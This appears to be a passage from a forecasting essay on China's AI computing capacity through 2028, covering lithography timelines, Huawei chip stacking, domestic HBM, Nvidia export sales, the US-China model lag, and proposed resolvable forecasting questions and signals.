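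| Event before the end of 2028 | Chance | Effect on China's usable total |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese EUV machines in volume production | Under 1% | Very little before 2030 |
| An Ascend with stacked logic dies | 2% | Up to twice the H100e per new chip |
| CXMT gives half its wafers to HBM | 10% | About 1.2 million H100e more |
| Nvidia's sales resume at the pace Washington approved | 15% | Up to 3.5 million H100e more |

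China finished a prototype EUV machine in early 2025, built partly from components of older ASML systems. TrendForce (2025), citing a Reuters investigation, reported that it produced EUV light but no working chips. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. In October 2026, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt EUV light source that was three to five years from mass production, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). ASML's first high-volume machine needed about 250 watts.

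The most careful public forecast comes from Low, Turner and Dean (2026), in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. They use ASML's history as a timetable, in two ways:

1. The industry took 23 years to get from its first EUV consortium in 1997 to TSMC's five-nanometre production with EUV in 2020. Counting 23 years from Beijing's first serious EUV plans, in 2015 or 2021, gives 2038 to 2044.
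2. China's 2025 prototype resembles the demonstration machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008. ASML needed another 12 to 14 years to reach commercial production, which gives 2037 to 2039.

These dates are based on one company's experience, and a follower can arrive sooner than the leader expects, as the Soviet Union did when it built an atomic bomb earlier than American estimates had predicted. Chinese engineers know that ASML tried xenon before settling on tin droplets for its light source, so they can skip xenon. China has also hired former ASML staff. But ASML relied on suppliers that were already the best in the world and on chipmakers willing to test unfinished machines, while Chinese chipmakers have avoided domestic machines whenever they could get ASML's.

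The Swiss bank UBS also thinks China is unlikely to have EUV machines within a decade, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). Korean specialists interviewed for Jo's *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (2026) agreed, and one thought the announcements might be meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless. Even halving ASML's 12 years gives 2031, so a forecast for 2028 can leave out EUV.

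The older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines that SMIC uses matter sooner. Low and colleagues expected Chinese versions good enough for seven-nanometre chips to reach commercial scale in the mid-2030s. A month later, The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reported that a state-owned company had begun making immersion DUV machines, the type SMIC needs. China plans to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML makes 130 a year (James, 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*). Those 25 machines would add only about a seventh to the roughly 180 DUV machines that China imported between 2021 and 2024, and outsiders don't know whether they can make seven-nanometre chips. The news is a reason to move the DUV forecast a few years earlier, but Chinese-built machines would matter for the 2028 total only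 if Western governments blocked all imports of DUV machines.

**LogicFolding** is Huawei's name for stacking logic dies, which fits more transistors into the same area and shortens the distance signals travel. Huawei first used it in a 2026 phone processor and reported 54% more transistors per square millimetre, 41% less power and a 13% higher clock speed. Epoch AI points out that the power and clock speed gains come from different settings, so a phone gets one or the other.

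A phone processor is an easy test of die stacking because it is small and runs cool. At the 70% yield that Epoch AI assumes for the phone chip, two dies stacked without testing would both work about half the time. At the same defect rate, two dies of 800 square millimetres would both work about 1% of the time. Huawei could test the dies first and stack only good ones, and the export controls don't cover the machines for that. It would still have to join two large, hot dies without ruining either. Its roadmap schedules the first stacked Ascend for 2030.

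Stacking therefore belongs in a forecast for the early 2030s. Huawei hopes to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031. Stacking would help Huawei most if memory were still scarce, because each gigabyte would then support more arithmetic.

**Faster domestic HBM.** The extra 1.2 million H100e would fall well inside the range for Chinese-made chips, so this event is the closest to ordinary forecast uncertainty. Even without it, Wang and colleagues expect CXMT's share of the world's HBM wafers to rise from 1% in 2025 to 12% in 2028. The effect would be larger by 2030. Epoch AI's optimistic case for that year requires China's memory makers to produce two million wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM. Huawei would then make more computing power in one year than the central estimate for China's entire stock in 2028.

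**Renewed chip sales.** If Nvidia delivered H200s throughout 2027 and 2028 at the pace Washington approved, about 879,000 in six months, it would add 3.5 million H100e, nearly half the central total. The net gain would be smaller because some buyers would order fewer Ascends.

Forecasters have a poor record on this event. One prediction of H200 sales for 2026 was almost five times too high because it took too little account of the Chinese government. For the event to happen, the US and Chinese governments would both have to keep allowing sales for two years, and Nvidia has not restarted the deliveries it halted in November.

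### From computing to capability

A range for computing says little about models until the forecaster adds another for the link between them. If capability depended only on training computing, the lag would follow from the ratio of the two countries' computing and the speed at which the leader's training runs grow:

lag in years = ln(ratio) ÷ ln(annual growth)

The computing used in leading training runs has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year. At today's computing ratio of between six and ten to one, the formula gives a lag of 15 to 19 months, but the measured lag is about five months. Chinese developers have therefore avoided between two-thirds and three-quarters of the delay, with the help of published methods, distillation and American chips, and by using a larger share of their computing on a few models.

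For 2028, ratios of nine to 18 imply a delay of 18 to 24 months. If Chinese developers still avoid the same share of that delay, the lag will be five to eight months. The lag could approach the full 18 months if Washington stops distillation and the supply of American chips, and American developers stop publishing useful methods. A lag of three months is also possible, but only if Chinese developers avoid at least five-sixths of the delay. A forecaster might reasonably report seven months, with a range from three to 18. Most of that range is unrelated to the chip count, so even a perfect figure for Huawei's output would not narrow it much.

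The lag gives China's position relative to the United States, so to predict what a Chinese model will be able to do on a given date, a forecaster also needs to know how fast US models are improving. Most people have underestimated this. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on political questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and only the heads of AI companies were somewhat too optimistic.

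Todd's own forecasts were among the bolder ones. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 94% in September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. He gives two reasons why his forecasts were too low. He set them halfway between the slow trend before 2024 and the faster one after it, and the faster one continued. He also read benchmark scores on an ordinary scale, where a rise from 2% to 4% looks trivial, but on a logarithmic scale it is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%.

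Todd chose which forecasts to score, and they include some successes, such as his prediction that AI would have little effect on GDP and employment so far. But some forecasts missed by several years, far more than the difference between a Chinese lag of five months and one of nine. A forecaster who had the lag exactly right in 2025 but used the typical expert's date for the American result would still have predicted a Chinese model's mathematical ability years too late.

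A forecaster should move expected dates for AI capabilities earlier but not adjust the chip count, because chip forecasts have been wrong in both directions. SemiAnalysis underestimated Huawei's output for 2026, while the forecast of H200 sales was far too high.

### Questions that someone can settle

Public forecasts about Chinese lithography differ by more than a decade, partly because forecasters are answering different questions. On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, forecasters in 2025 gave a 90% chance that a Chinese factory would use EUV in volume production before 2033. Low and colleagues put the same step around 2037 or later. Only 35 people contributed to the Metaculus forecast, and the question's title does not specify who made the machine, so an imported one might count.

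Another question, Metaculus' *When will China manufacture extreme ultraviolet lithography equipment domestically?* (2023), had a median answer of November 2027. The answer depends on what counts as "fully functional", and Low and colleagues note that a single prototype could qualify many years before factories had machines they could use. "Pre-commercial" is just as loose, since it would have described ASML's EUV machines at any time from 2006 to 2019.

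A good question fixes the date, the source and the rule in advance. These would test the main parts of the forecast:

| Question | Source | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| How many H100e did Huawei make in 2027? | Epoch AI's estimate on 30 June 2028 | Use the median, by peak speed; cancel the question if Epoch AI has published none |
| Will an Ascend sold by the end of 2027 contain HBM from CXMT? | A published teardown | Yes if the laboratory identifies CXMT from the memory dies themselves |
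| Will Nvidia sell over $5 billion of licensed AI chips to China in its 2028 financial year? | Nvidia's annual report | Count delivered chips only, whatever Washington has approved |
| Will a Chinese chipmaker sell chips printed with EUV by the end of 2032? | A teardown of a product on general sale | Yes whoever built the machine; ask about the builder separately |
| How far behind is the best Chinese model on 31 December 2028? | The Epoch Capabilities Index | Count months since an American model first had an equal or higher score |
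| Will a model pre-trained only on Chinese chips lead the Chinese models on that index before 2028? | The developer's technical report | The report must name the chips, their number and the length of the run |

Answers to questions like these are becoming easier to get. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on standard forecasting questions. But officials usually need answers to conditional questions, such as how much the lag would change if Washington allowed H200 sales again. Alexander lists these first among the remaining challenges. They are hard to score because only one of the two policies will happen.

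### Signs that should move the forecast

Langdao Silex's light source is a weak sign, like Iraq's aluminium tubes, because a start-up seeking money would show a 15-watt prototype whether or not it was on course for a working machine. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, told Jo that China had announced a different lithography machine a few years earlier and that he had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production. A report that SMIC was running large numbers of wafers through Chinese DUV machines would be much stronger evidence, since SMIC would lose money if the machines did not work. Low and colleagues rank such use among the most valuable signs to watch.

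Teardowns can help show whether domestic HBM is ahead of schedule if the laboratory checks how many dies are in each Chinese-made stack. The Ascend 950DT comes in a version with 96 gigabytes of memory, probably in eight-die stacks, and another with 144 gigabytes, probably in 12-die stacks. A forecaster might start with a 25% chance that CXMT is far ahead of SemiAnalysis's forecast. Finding Chinese eight-die stacks might be 90% likely if CXMT is far ahead and 60% likely if it is not, which would raise the 25% only to 33%. Finding Chinese 12-die stacks might be 40% likely if CXMT is far ahead and 10% likely if it is not, which would raise the 25% to 57%.

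Changes in CXMT's HBM output will be slow to appear in its accounts. If the company makes finished stacks equivalent to about 90,000 HBM wafers in 2026, they will be worth roughly $500 million at $15 a gigabyte. That is 1% of the revenue that Wang and colleagues expect, too little to stand out. Their forecast implies HBM revenue of several billion dollars by 2028, so accounts that still show almost none then would be good evidence that the ramp has failed. Equipment orders give an earlier sign of progress on LogicFolding. China's share of sales at Besi, the Dutch company that leads in die-bonding machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. But Chinese memory makers use similar bonding, so only part of the increase could come from Huawei.

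Disclosures of training hardware are the best evidence on utilisation, but developers can leave out important details, as Cunningham found with Meituan's LongCat. If a leading developer trained a model on tens of thousands of Ascends and reported the run's length and failure rate, that would justify raising the 0.8 in the worked example and narrowing its range. If the developer instead went back to Nvidia chips partway through, as DeepSeek did in 2025, the figure should come down.
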